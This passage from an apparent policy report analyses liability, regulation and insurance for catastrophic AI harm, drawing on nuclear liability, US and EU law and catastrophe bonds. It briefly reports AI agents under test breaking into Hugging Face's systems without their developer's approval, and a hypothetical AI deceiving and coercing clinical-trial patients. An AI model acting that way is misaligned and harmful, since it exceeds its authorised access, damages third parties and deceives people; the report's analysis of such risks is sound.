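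In Rees's account, peer pressure was also not enough by itself, and the institute's influence depended on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's power to shut a plant. The institute had criticised the managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In 1987 the Commission closed the plant, partly because operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then took its complaints to the company's board, and the company replaced its leaders only after that.

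Rees's book and John Gudgel's 2022 work on nuclear insurers as private regulators are both case studies. Such studies can show how inspectors changed what a company did, but not how many accidents the inspections prevented or whether the institute would have been stricter if owners had faced unlimited liability.

### Other reasons for care

Losing the reactor would probably cost an owner much more than liability would. In the $20 billion model, a firm with only $165.9 million at stake would spend nothing on care. If an accident would also cost it $2 billion in cleanup, lost equipment and replacement electricity, it would spend enough to cut the yearly risk from 10% to 0.9%. An owner can suffer such a loss even if little radiation escapes, as happened at Three Mile Island.

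State regulators partly determine how much of that loss the owner bears, because they decide what it may charge its customers. The owner has less reason to prevent an accident if it can recover the cost through higher prices, but more reason to install safety equipment if it can recover the cost of that equipment. Dubin and Rothwell therefore urged Congress to consider these state decisions when it set the terms of nuclear liability.

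Neither capped liability nor the loss of the plant gives an owner much reason to limit harm to its neighbours, so precautions such as containment buildings and evacuation plans depend heavily on the Commission, which can refuse to license a plant without them. If a cap has weakened safety, the effect is most likely to appear in such precautions where they go beyond what the Commission requires.

It would be hard to find that effect in the safety record. The Commission's new rules, the industry's inspections, the mutual's insurance and the owners' fear of another accident all began within a few years after 1979. American plants have had far fewer unplanned shutdowns since then, but any of these changes could be responsible. Congress raised the retrospective premium for all large reactors at once in 1988, so researchers had no comparison group of similar American plants, as Boomhower had when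 studying Texas oil producers.

Comparing countries reveals almost nothing about a cap's effect on safety. The worst accident in a country with unlimited liability followed a tsunami, the worst in the United States did little harm outside the plant, and the two countries had different regulators, reactors and natural hazards. The subsidy estimates, Dubin and Rothwell's simulation and Rees's account of the industry don't isolate the cap's effect either, so the case that it weakened safety still rests mainly on theory.

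## What do laws and recent bills make frontier AI developers pay for?

In the United States, a frontier AI developer that causes a disaster faces the same tort law as any other company. Unlike nuclear laws, no statute caps its liability, requires it to insure against a catastrophe or directs every claim to one defendant. Several states now impose safety duties and fines on developers, but victims must still rely mainly on negligence and product liability.

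### The default in the United States

A victim who sues for negligence must first show that the developer owed them a duty of care. Courts usually accept this duty when a company's own conduct creates a foreseeable risk of physical injury. They are more reluctant when someone else inflicts the harm, because the law generally doesn't hold one person responsible for another's crimes.

Suppose a terrorist makes a pathogen with a model's help. The victims would have to prove that he would have failed without the model, which is difficult if textbooks contain the same instructions. They would also have to identify a safeguard that a reasonable developer would have added. The developer would then argue that the terrorist's crime, not its own carelessness, was the legal cause of the harm. That argument is weaker if the crime was foreseeable, and developers' own safety reports often discuss this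 kind of misuse.

Product liability covers defective design and missing warnings. In many states, a design claim requires proof that a safer design was feasible, which is close to proving negligence, even though lawyers often call product liability strict. The law is also unsettled on whether an AI system is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's death, but only where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed.

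Some state legislators want to settle such questions by statute. The *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), a bill introduced in February, would set rules for suits against developers over defective design, inadequate warnings and broken warranties. Under that bill and the similar *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), a company that substantially changed an AI system before using it would be liable as if it had developed the system.

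Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot avoid liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The company can still dispute causation or foreseeability.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part.

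Hugging Face could sue OpenAI for negligence to recover what it spent investigating and repairing the damage. Causation would be easier to prove than in the pathogen case because the harm didn't depend on a criminal's actions. Hugging Face would still have to show that a reasonable developer would have contained the test better, and the technical report OpenAI published on the incident could help it do so. OpenAI might argue that Hugging Face's own security was careless, which, if proven, would reduce the damages in most states.

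The type of loss may be a bigger obstacle. Courts often refuse to compensate purely economic losses caused by negligence, as they did with exporters and longshoremen after the Baltimore bridge collapse. Hugging Face would need to argue that the agents damaged or interfered with its computers and data. A customer that lost only working time would have a weaker claim. A user whose private data the agents had seen would need to prove that this caused harm.

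Two other grounds fit less well. Product liability normally applies to products that a company sells or supplies, but OpenAI was testing its own system. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims sue over intentional, unauthorised access to a computer, but it is unclear whose intention counts when agents break in without their developer's approval.

A National Law Review commentary on that summer's incidents adds that responsibility is divided when different companies develop, test and deploy a system. Each can blame the others, and victims have to work out whom to sue, which they don't have to do under nuclear channelling.

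### State safety laws and fines

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as largely similar to the other two, but the first to require an annual audit by an independent third party.

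| Law | In force | Maximum fine per violation | New right for victims to sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | January 2026 | $1 million | None |
| RAISE Act | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million | None |
| SB 315 | January 2027; plans and audits from January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million | None |

None of the three laws changes what victims can recover. Illinois lawmakers amended SB 315 to make clear that it doesn't let private citizens sue over violations, according to the Daily Herald. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), as the law is titled, also preserves all existing rights and remedies, so a victim can still bring an ordinary negligence claim. Only the state attorney general collects the fines.

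These fines are tiny compared with the damage from a catastrophe. SB 315's audit rule covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $3 million fine is less than 0.6% of a year's revenue for any of them. But the state can fine a developer without waiting for an accident. If skipping a test raised the yearly chance of a disaster by 0.1 percentage points, a $3 million fine that was certain to be imposed would deter the developer as much as $3 billion of liability for the disaster. The fine deters less if the state rarely detects violations, and it has no effect on precautions that the developer never put in its plan.

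The laws may help victims indirectly. Courts in many states treat the violation of a safety statute as evidence of carelessness, and a victim's lawyer can compare a developer's published plan with what the developer did. SB 315 also requires developers to publish redacted audit reports. But it exempts incident reports from the state's freedom of information law, so victims may have to sue to get them.

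California has also enacted SB 813, which concerns private bodies that check developers' safety work. The effect of such a scheme on damages depends on the legal effect of a favourable finding. An early version of the bill, in 2025, would have given certified developers a defence against claims for injury and property damage. Without such a clause, a certificate is at most evidence of reasonable care, and a court can still find the developer negligent.

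### Illinois's SB 3444

SB 3444, a bill that Senator Bill Cunningham filed in Illinois in February 2026, would have changed what victims could recover. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly), as the bill is titled, provides that a developer owes nothing for a "critical harm" if it meets certain conditions. A critical harm means the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, that a frontier model causes or materially enables in either of these ways:

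- through the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it

The shield could cover a much larger version of the Hugging Face break-in, because the agents acted on their own, but it would not cover an attack that a hacker directed using a model.

To qualify for protection, the developer must have published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model, and published a report on the model's risks at release. It must also not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known serious risk, so a developer that carelessly overlooked a danger would keep its protection.

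The protocol must summarise the developer's tests, risk thresholds, safeguards and cybersecurity, but the bill sets no minimum level of safety. The developer has to follow the protocol only until release, so one that later neglected the monitoring it had promised could still qualify unless it was reckless. The bill also waives the requirement for both documents if the developer doesn't reasonably foresee a material difference between the new model and one it has already evaluated in a similar way.

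A developer with a similar protocol could qualify instead by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or by agreeing to let a federal agency test its models. It is less clear how the conditions would apply to an accident during testing, before the developer had released the model or was required to publish a report on it.

OpenAI supported the bill. *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026) reports the company's view that the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. In testimony, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer warned against inconsistent state requirements and called for a federal framework. Consistent rules would make compliance easier, which is a reason for common safety standards but not for victims to lose their claims. A better argument for the shield is that it would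 reward developers for disclosing their tests and safeguards.

Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card", according to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). The legal scholar Anat Lior told Munis that fault often doesn't matter when companies engage in highly dangerous activities, so the bill set the bar very low by protecting all developers except those who were intentional or reckless. Gabriel Weil, another legal scholar, objected that developers would get near-total protection in return for very little.

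Anthropic preferred SB 3261, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* (Illinois General Assembly). It would have required safety plans, incident reports and yearly audits, and would have banned large developers from using or deploying a model that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk. Munis reports that it would also have made developers liable for harm to children, but the bill's text provides only for fines, which the attorney general would collect. The ban could still have helped victims in a negligence case by setting a legal standard for the developer's conduct.

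Neither bill became law in the spring session. SB 3444 went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee on May 22 without a recorded committee vote (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). SB 3261 was still in committee in early May, when its sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, helped advance SB 315. The enacted law keeps SB 3261's yearly audits but drops its ban on unreasonable risk.

### How a conditional shield differs from a cap

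Unlike a cap, a shield removes the liability entirely if the developer meets its conditions. Suppose an AI agent, acting on its own, damages other companies' computers, and a court finds its developer careless but not reckless. The developer has $30 billion in assets. The amounts below are in billions of dollars.

| Harm | Pays with no cap | Pays with a $1 billion cap | Pays under SB 3444, conditions met |
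|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1 | 0 |
| 20 | 20 | 1 | 0 |

Under the shield, the developer pays more for the smallest accident than for the largest. A shutdown system that reduced the harm from $1.2 billion to $900 million would raise the developer's liability from nothing to $900 million. The shield could therefore penalise a developer for limiting damage, whereas a cap only removes the incentive to limit damage above the cap.

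Under ordinary negligence law, a developer that meets the standard also pays nothing, but a court decides what reasonable care requires. Under SB 3444, the developer writes most of the standard itself. In the $20 billion model, if the developer's protocol required only $30 million of care a year, about a third of the ideal amount, the yearly probability of an accident would be 2.2% instead of 0.1%, and liability would give the developer little reason to do more.

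A shielded developer could still be liable if a court found it reckless. Suppose it could pay for a $20 billion accident and expected a court to find it reckless one time in twenty, however much care it took. Its average liability per accident would be $1 billion, enough in the model to bring the yearly probability of an accident down to 2%. If more care also made a finding of recklessness less likely, the developer would have a stronger incentive to take care. It could also lose customers and investors, with or without the shield.

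An Illinois liability shield also could not have protected developers nationwide. A pandemic or a large cyberattack would harm people in many states, and a court outside Illinois might apply its own state's law.

### Proposals in Congress

Congress has considered one bill that would expand developers' liability and another that would limit it, but has enacted neither. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people bring federal product liability claims over AI systems. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would give developers conditional protection from liability when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use their systems with clients.

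Most of the recent debate has been about overriding state safety laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). An executive order cannot repeal a state's tort law, although a court could strike down a particular statute.

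The FRONTIER Act, introduced by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan on July 23, 2026, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets, but says the bill preserves generally applicable laws. Ordinary negligence claims should therefore survive. If SB 3444 had passed, the federal bill might also have ended its shield, because SB 3444 would lapse once overlapping federal requirements took effect.

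A developer that broke the FRONTIER Act's transparency or audit rules could owe up to $1 million per violation per day, or up to $365 million for a violation that lasted a year. The Commerce Secretary could also suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer that defied the order could owe up to $10 million per violation per day. Developers would therefore risk suspension as well as damages, much as reactor operators risk being shut down.

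*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require the largest developers to hire a licensed organisation to assess whether they kept catastrophic risk acceptably low. Victims of a catastrophe could sue that auditor only for death or serious physical injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct, so an auditor that carelessly approved a dangerous model would owe them nothing. The developer would remain liable. The clause would therefore protect a supplier, as nuclear channelling does, but it would not guarantee a fund for victims.

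Trahan has since changed her position. On November 19 she released an outline that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that she may proceed without Obernolte. Democrats won both chambers in November, and any bill that Congress has not passed by early January must start again.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a separate bill. It would create a duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block some releases and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The negotiators had published no text by mid-September. The duty of care would help victims only if they could rely on it in court, and the override of state laws could hurt them if it covered tort claims.

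### The European Union

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault easier to prove. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused a system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

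A new Product Liability Directive will still apply to products that companies put on the market or into service from December 9, 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. The developer is strictly liable for a defect, but a victim must normally prove that the product was defective and caused the harm. A court can presume either point if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that it is likely. A crime by someone else doesn't reduce the developer's liability if a defect also contributed to the harm.

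Only individuals can claim under the Directive, which covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data not used for work. Companies, and people with purely economic losses, must rely on other national law, which the withdrawn directive would have made easier to use.

The new rules would do little for a company in Hugging Face's position. It is not an individual, its servers are business property, and a developer has a defence if it never put the system on the market or into service. That defence could also apply in other cases, because some dangerous AI accidents may happen during internal testing. Someone injured by a terrorist who had help from a released model would have a better claim, but would still need to show that the model was defective and had not merely supplied accurate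 information.

The new Directive no longer lets countries cap a producer's total liability, and it forbids contracts or national laws from limiting what a developer owes an injured person under the Directive. The old directive, from 1985, allowed caps of at least €70 million for deaths and injuries from identical products with the same defect. Germany set its cap at €85 million. Products already on the market generally stay under the old rules, unless a later change is substantial enough to make them new products.

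The Directive therefore makes AI developers liable without limit for the harms it covers but, unlike German nuclear law, does not require them to carry insurance or prove that they could pay. After an AI catastrophe, a European victim could win full damages in court but not receive them all because the developer had too little money.

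## How much catastrophic AI liability will insurers carry?

Insurers are currently willing to carry very little catastrophic AI liability. The largest reported limits on cover for AI risks are in the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, while specialist insurers estimate the biggest developers' potential liabilities at tens or hundreds of billions. A rich developer could pay some of the difference itself, but if an accident were large enough, the victims or the state would bear the rest.

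### The cover on sale in late 2026

Munich Re, a company that mainly insures other insurers, offers a policy against errors by AI models with a limit of up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. That would cover at most 0.25% of the losses from a $20 billion accident. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover and could afford it, but nobody sells it. Some people in the industry want the government to cover what insurers won't.

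Developers also hold ordinary business policies, such as general liability and cyber insurance, which may pay for some AI losses. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported, as relayed by Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Plan To Use Investor Funds To Settle Multibillion-Dollar Lawsuits*, that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. OpenAI then had roughly $60 billion from investors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, so the cover equalled about 0.5% of that sum. It was considering setting aside some of the investor money for claims, or creating a captive, an insurer that a company owns to cover its own risks. Either step would earmark money for claims, but a captive funded only by OpenAI would not add anyone else's money.

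A small policy can still help a developer, because it shows regulators and investors that an outsider examined the risk and accepted part of it. Insurers often test a model in simulations before setting terms, and those tests may reveal faults. But like the nuclear insurers, an insurer with such a low limit has little reason to reward precautions that make a catastrophe smaller but no less likely.

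The venture capitalist David Sacks, who sits on a White House task force on AI, has suggested that insurance could also put pressure on executives. If staff reported a safety problem internally under the industry's voluntary agreement, an insurer might sometimes refuse to cover the directors' personal liability. Executives would then have a reason to fix the problem, but also to discourage anyone from writing it down, as happened with cyber insurance.

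### Anthropic's warning to investors

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the American public. In it, Anthropic warns that its insurance may not cover all its liability for harm from its models, whether someone misuses them or they act in unintended ways. After a catastrophe, any single insurer might lack enough capacity or expertise, and so might "the insurance industry in the aggregate," according to the passage National Law Review quotes. Anthropic adds that it may be unable to buy some kinds of AI cover on reasonable terms, or at all.

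The finance professor Jay Ritter points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies about to sell shares commonly list a wide range of risks. The passage is a legal warning, with no estimate of how likely or how large a catastrophe would be. Lewin-Smith agrees that the cover doesn't exist, though his company sells AI insurance and gains if developers think such insurance is scarce.

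In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, and its insurers covered only part of that (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Anthropic's IPO filing also discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to pay for someone else's losses without limit.

### What makes a risk insurable

Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, list six conditions for private insurance. Three of them are especially hard to meet for catastrophic AI risks: insurers must be able to estimate how likely and how large losses are, the largest possible loss must be bounded, and losses must be mostly independent, so that they don't all arrive together. (The other three are that losses are accidental, that both sides can accept the premium, and that the policyholder doesn't cause losses on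 purpose or become careless.)

AI losses so far are a poor guide to catastrophic ones. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) examined reported AI incidents, American lawsuits, state laws and the policy documents licensed insurers file with state regulators. The incidents mainly involved misinformation, while the lawsuits were mainly about intellectual property. RAND found a mismatch between businesses' rapid adoption of AI and a fragmented insurance market, in which some policies cover AI losses, some exclude them and others don't mention them. It also identified five ways AI could cause losses to build up across several types of insurance.

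Insurers can use these findings to predict next year's ordinary claims, but they can learn almost nothing from a thousand copyright suits about the chance that a model will help someone make a pathogen. The filings also leave out much of the specialist market, where insurers often don't have to file their policy wording with the states.

Developers may also replace an AI model before insurers have several years of claims for it. Insurers can't always find out how much their customers depend on AI. Digi24's *Avertismentul Anthropic* reports that, according to Zurich North America, companies don't always know where their own employees use it.

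A policy limit caps an insurer's loss on each policy, but it doesn't help much if thousands of customers claim at once.

### One fault in a shared model

Suppose an insurer sells policies with a $10 million limit to 1,000 businesses, and each business has a 1% chance of making a full claim in a given year. The insurer expects ten claims a year, costing $100 million. If the claims are independent, the chance of more than 20 is below 0.2%, so an insurer with $200 million available can pay every claim in almost any year.

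Now suppose all 1,000 businesses use the same AI model, and there is a 1% chance each year of a fault that triggers every policy. Claims still average $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in a year when the fault occurs. The table assumes that keeping money available for claims costs the insurer 5% of that money a year.

| | Independent claims | One shared fault |
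|---|---|---|
| Average claims (a year) | $100 million | $100 million |
| Money needed for a bad year | $200 million | $10 billion |
| Cost of keeping it available (a year) | $10 million | $500 million |
| Break-even premium per policy | $110,000 | $600,000 |

The premium is more than five times as high even though each customer is no more likely to claim. Selling more policies normally makes an insurer's total claims more predictable relative to its income, but here it only increases the loss in a bad year, to $20 billion for 2,000 policies. If the 1,000 customers were split evenly among five models with unrelated faults, one fault would cost $2 billion.

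A real fault would probably not trigger every policy in full. Even if it triggered only a tenth of them, the insurer would owe $1 billion, ten times its average claims. The insurer can protect itself by limiting its total cover for users of any one model. If it could afford to lose $500 million in a single event, it could sell those users only 50 of these policies, however unlikely the fault.

Insurers usually pass some of their largest risks to reinsurers, which can pay for a hurricane in Florida with premiums from the rest of the world. That works less well for an AI model used everywhere, because one failure could leave insurers in many countries needing the reinsurers' money at the same time. Leung and colleagues consider dependence on a few models the clearest new obstacle to insuring AI. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a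 very large loss at one company, but not a mistake by a model provider that harmed many customers at once.

### Exclusions in general liability policies

Most of the AI risk that insurers cover falls under policies that don't mention AI. Aon puts this "silent" share at more than 90%, according to Hindustan Times. Such cover can compensate victims, but it does little for prevention, because an insurer that never asked about AI can't charge careless users more.

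In 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. They attach to general liability policies, which normally cover a business when it injures outsiders or damages their property. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes three of them:

| Form | What it removes if generative AI is involved |
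|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, such as defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under the cover for products and completed work |

By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies in 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. The number of filings doesn't show how many customers have lost cover. The insurer AIG, for instance, says it adopts Verisk's forms automatically, which gives it the option to use them later. Bloomberg Law says insurers have so far made limited use of AI exclusions.

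Verisk is also considering exclusions for AI agents, and Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that exclusions are spreading through policies that cover professional mistakes.

Small differences in wording can change what a policy covers. An exclusion of claims "for" harmful AI output is fairly narrow, but an exclusion of claims "arising out of" AI output can reach losses only loosely connected to it. Suppose a delivery driver hits a pedestrian while following a route that an AI system planned. The insurer would have a much better argument for refusing the claim under the second wording.

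Other policies may not cover the AI harms that general liability policies exclude. Cyber insurance usually excludes bodily injury and physical damage, according to Digi24. If an AI system in a factory injured a visitor, the general liability policy might exclude the claim because it involved AI, and the cyber policy might exclude it because it involved bodily injury.

Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told leading insurers in October that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to look elsewhere. Marsh makes money from arranging cover, but its complaint that exclusions will cause more disputes is plausible, because what is covered depends heavily on their wording.

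Allen (2026) warns in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that businesses may adopt AI more slowly if insurers won't cover it. But slower adoption is a loss only if the uses that businesses give up would have done more good than harm.

### Cover for users and cover for developers

Most new AI policies cover businesses that use AI, and few cover the companies that train the models. The insurer Cowbell, for example, plans to sell a policy to small and medium-sized American businesses from January 1, 2027. It covers losses when an AI agent exceeds its authority, leaks data or acts without a required approval, and may also cover claims for injury and property damage, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*.

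Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products, policy types and exclusions, including 14 that expressly cover some AI risk. They relied mainly on what insurers say publicly, so they treat their count of covered threats as an upper limit. A policy may apply only to one named model used for its stated purpose. Some policies exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain, which could rule out most businesses that use a frontier model.

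A user's insurance and a developer's insurance can pay out very differently after the same accident. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a typical cyber policy held by the victim could have paid for the investigation, data restoration and lost business, according to Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026). Such policies cover unauthorised access by a person or a program. A developer's cyber policy doesn't automatically cover an attack by the developer's agents on someone else. The developer's cover for professional mistakes might, but usually only if the claimant alleges that the developer did something wrong.

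If the victim's insurer pays, the developer loses nothing unless the insurer sues it. Insurers can usually take over a policyholder's claim against whoever caused the loss, but they face the same problems as the policyholder would in proving fault and recovering economic losses. They are also generally bound by any terms the policyholder accepted that limit the developer's liability. Insurance for users can therefore compensate many victims without making developers more careful.

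### Could the largest developers pay?

At least one independent AI company now has enough assets to cover a $20 billion accident. Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on September 30, 2026, more than six times that amount, and had $33.24 billion of revenue in the first nine months of the year, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It expected about $79.4 billion more from its share offering in November, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports.

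The table compares four possible losses with a $50 million policy and with the money Anthropic had at the end of September. The smallest loss is the size of Anthropic's copyright settlement.

| Liability | Share a $50 million policy pays | Share the company's cash could pay |
|---|---|---|
| $1.5 billion | 3.3% | 100% |
| $20 billion | 0.25% | 100% |
| $200 billion | 0.025% | 66% |
| $1 trillion | 0.005% | 13% |

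The last column assumes that the victims could take all of the cash, but other creditors would want some of it. Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within a year. Most of its cloud computing contracts cannot be cancelled, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

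Suppose a developer has $200 billion in cash when a catastrophe bankrupts it. It owes victims $400 billion and suppliers another $400 billion for contracts it can't honour. If all of them rank equally, each gets 25 cents on the dollar, so the victims receive $100 billion. Without the suppliers' claims, they would have received the full $200 billion. Victims would get more if suppliers reduced their claims by renting their computers to someone else, and less if lenders had a legal right to particular assets.

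A court can't collect a company's market value. At the offer price of $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion counting shares promised to employees and others. To turn that value into money for victims, the company would have to sell new shares or borrow, and investors would provide money only if they expected enough profit after the victims had been paid.

A catastrophe would reduce those expected profits just when the company needed to raise money. Customers might leave, and a regulator might suspend its models. If the accident created $400 billion of liability and left a business worth $150 billion, new investors' money would mostly go to the victims, so few would invest. Share prices can also fall quickly without a catastrophe. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on November 19 and closed at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO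 price*). That 13% fall reduced the company's market value by roughly $260 billion, about twice the cash it had held in September.

Like the threat of closure, shareholders' possible losses give a company reason to take care, even if victims could never collect the lost value. For a company with a trillion-dollar market value, more insurance would therefore mainly help compensate victims of the very largest accidents. But a start-up with $2 billion in assets would still be judgment-proof in a $20 billion accident.

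### Catastrophe bonds

Investors could provide some of the money that insurers won't. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. An AI version would work as follows:

1. The developer sets up a separate legal entity, which sells bonds to investors.
2. The entity keeps the investors' money in safe assets as collateral.
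3. The developer pays the investors a yearly return, called a coupon, which acts like an insurance premium.
4. If an event that meets the bond's definition of a catastrophe (the trigger) occurs, some or all of the collateral goes towards compensation, and the investors lose that amount. Otherwise they get their money back when the bond ends.

Investors in a catastrophe bond put up the money before any accident, so victims' compensation doesn't depend on the developer or an insurer staying solvent. An investor that puts only a small part of its money into the bond can also afford to lose the whole investment.

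AI Frontiers assumes that investors would lose an average of 2% of the collateral a year, which is a guess because there is no record of AI catastrophes to calculate it from. It also assumes they would want an extra four to six times that amount for taking an uncertain risk, so the coupon would be 10% to 14% of the collateral. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, their bonds could provide $350 million to $500 million, at most 2.5% of the cost of a $20 billion accident. AI Frontiers suggests the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, depending partly on whether regulators made the bonds compulsory.

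At those prices, $100 million of cover costs a developer $10 million to $14 million a year, although the average payout is only $2 million. A company with over $100 billion in cash has little reason to buy it unless the law requires it. AI Frontiers would also charge safer developers a lower coupon, based on an independent safety index. But even the difference between 10% and 14% is only $4 million a year on $100 million of collateral, which wouldn't pay for much safety work at a frontier developer.

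Investors like hurricane bonds partly because hurricanes have little effect on the stock market. An AI catastrophe would probably lower AI share prices, so investors who owned both AI catastrophe bonds and AI shares would lose on both at once. They would want a higher coupon, or might protect themselves by betting against technology shares.

The hardest part is defining the trigger. A hurricane bond can pay out when the wind reaches a certain speed, but no instrument measures an AI catastrophe. AI Frontiers considers three kinds of trigger:

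- **A court award.** This ties the payout to proven harm, but victims may wait years.
- **A measurable event,** such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources. This pays quickly, but the event may not match the harm. A trigger based on unauthorised access might have paid out after the Hugging Face break-in, which the company contained, yet pay nothing after a pandemic that a model helped to cause.
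- **Total AI losses across the industry.** Nobody has to decide which developer was responsible, but each developer's own care then has less effect on whether the bond pays. The flat retrospective premiums in nuclear power have a similar weakness.

AI Frontiers suggests combining them, so that the money would be set aside after a measurable event and held until a court confirmed liability. This would protect the money during the case, but victims would still have to wait for the court.

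Investors would examine a bond's trigger closely before buying, but mainly to make sure it wasn't too easy to set off. They would have no reason to reject a trigger so narrow that the bond almost never paid out, and would accept a lower coupon for it. A developer legally required to issue bonds would therefore choose the narrowest trigger it could, unless a regulator wrote the definition.

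## What have scholars and institutes proposed for catastrophic AI harm?

The largest AI accidents could cost more than a developer and its insurers can pay, and scholars disagree about what to do about the rest. Some want the developer to pay for the risk in advance, through damages in smaller cases or a fee to the government. Others would raise the money from rival developers or taxpayers after an accident.

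### Punitive damages for a catastrophe that hasn't happened

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large to compensate. Nobody could sue after human extinction, and a much smaller disaster could still bankrupt everyone responsible.

Weil proposes that companies that train or deploy advanced AI systems be strictly liable, with no cap. His *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* explains that he thinks negligence is not enough because, under current law, a victim can't argue that "don't build the system" was a reasonable precaution. Courts could instead treat training unpredictable, uncontrollable systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, or a legislature could tell them to. *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis,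 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, offers states a model bill that would do this.

Companies would also have to carry more insurance for systems with more dangerous capabilities. Before training, the requirement would depend on the capabilities the developer expects, and before deployment, on those measured in testing. A developer that could not persuade an insurer to sell it an affordable policy could not train or deploy the system.

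The most unusual part is a new use of punitive damages, which a court adds on top of compensation. Weil imagines an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces some, who fall ill and sue. Their lawsuit would show that the system's goals differ from what its makers intended, and the makers were lucky to learn this from a case with survivors. If deploying the system had created a 1-in-a-million chance of human extinction, they would owe punitive damages equal to a millionth of the value of everything extinction would destroy. At $10 million for each of 8 billion lives, that comes to $80 billion.

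### How a court would set the award

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for each plaintiff's punitive damages, *S*:

*S* = *N* × (*C_P* / *C_T*) × (*E_P* / *E_A*).

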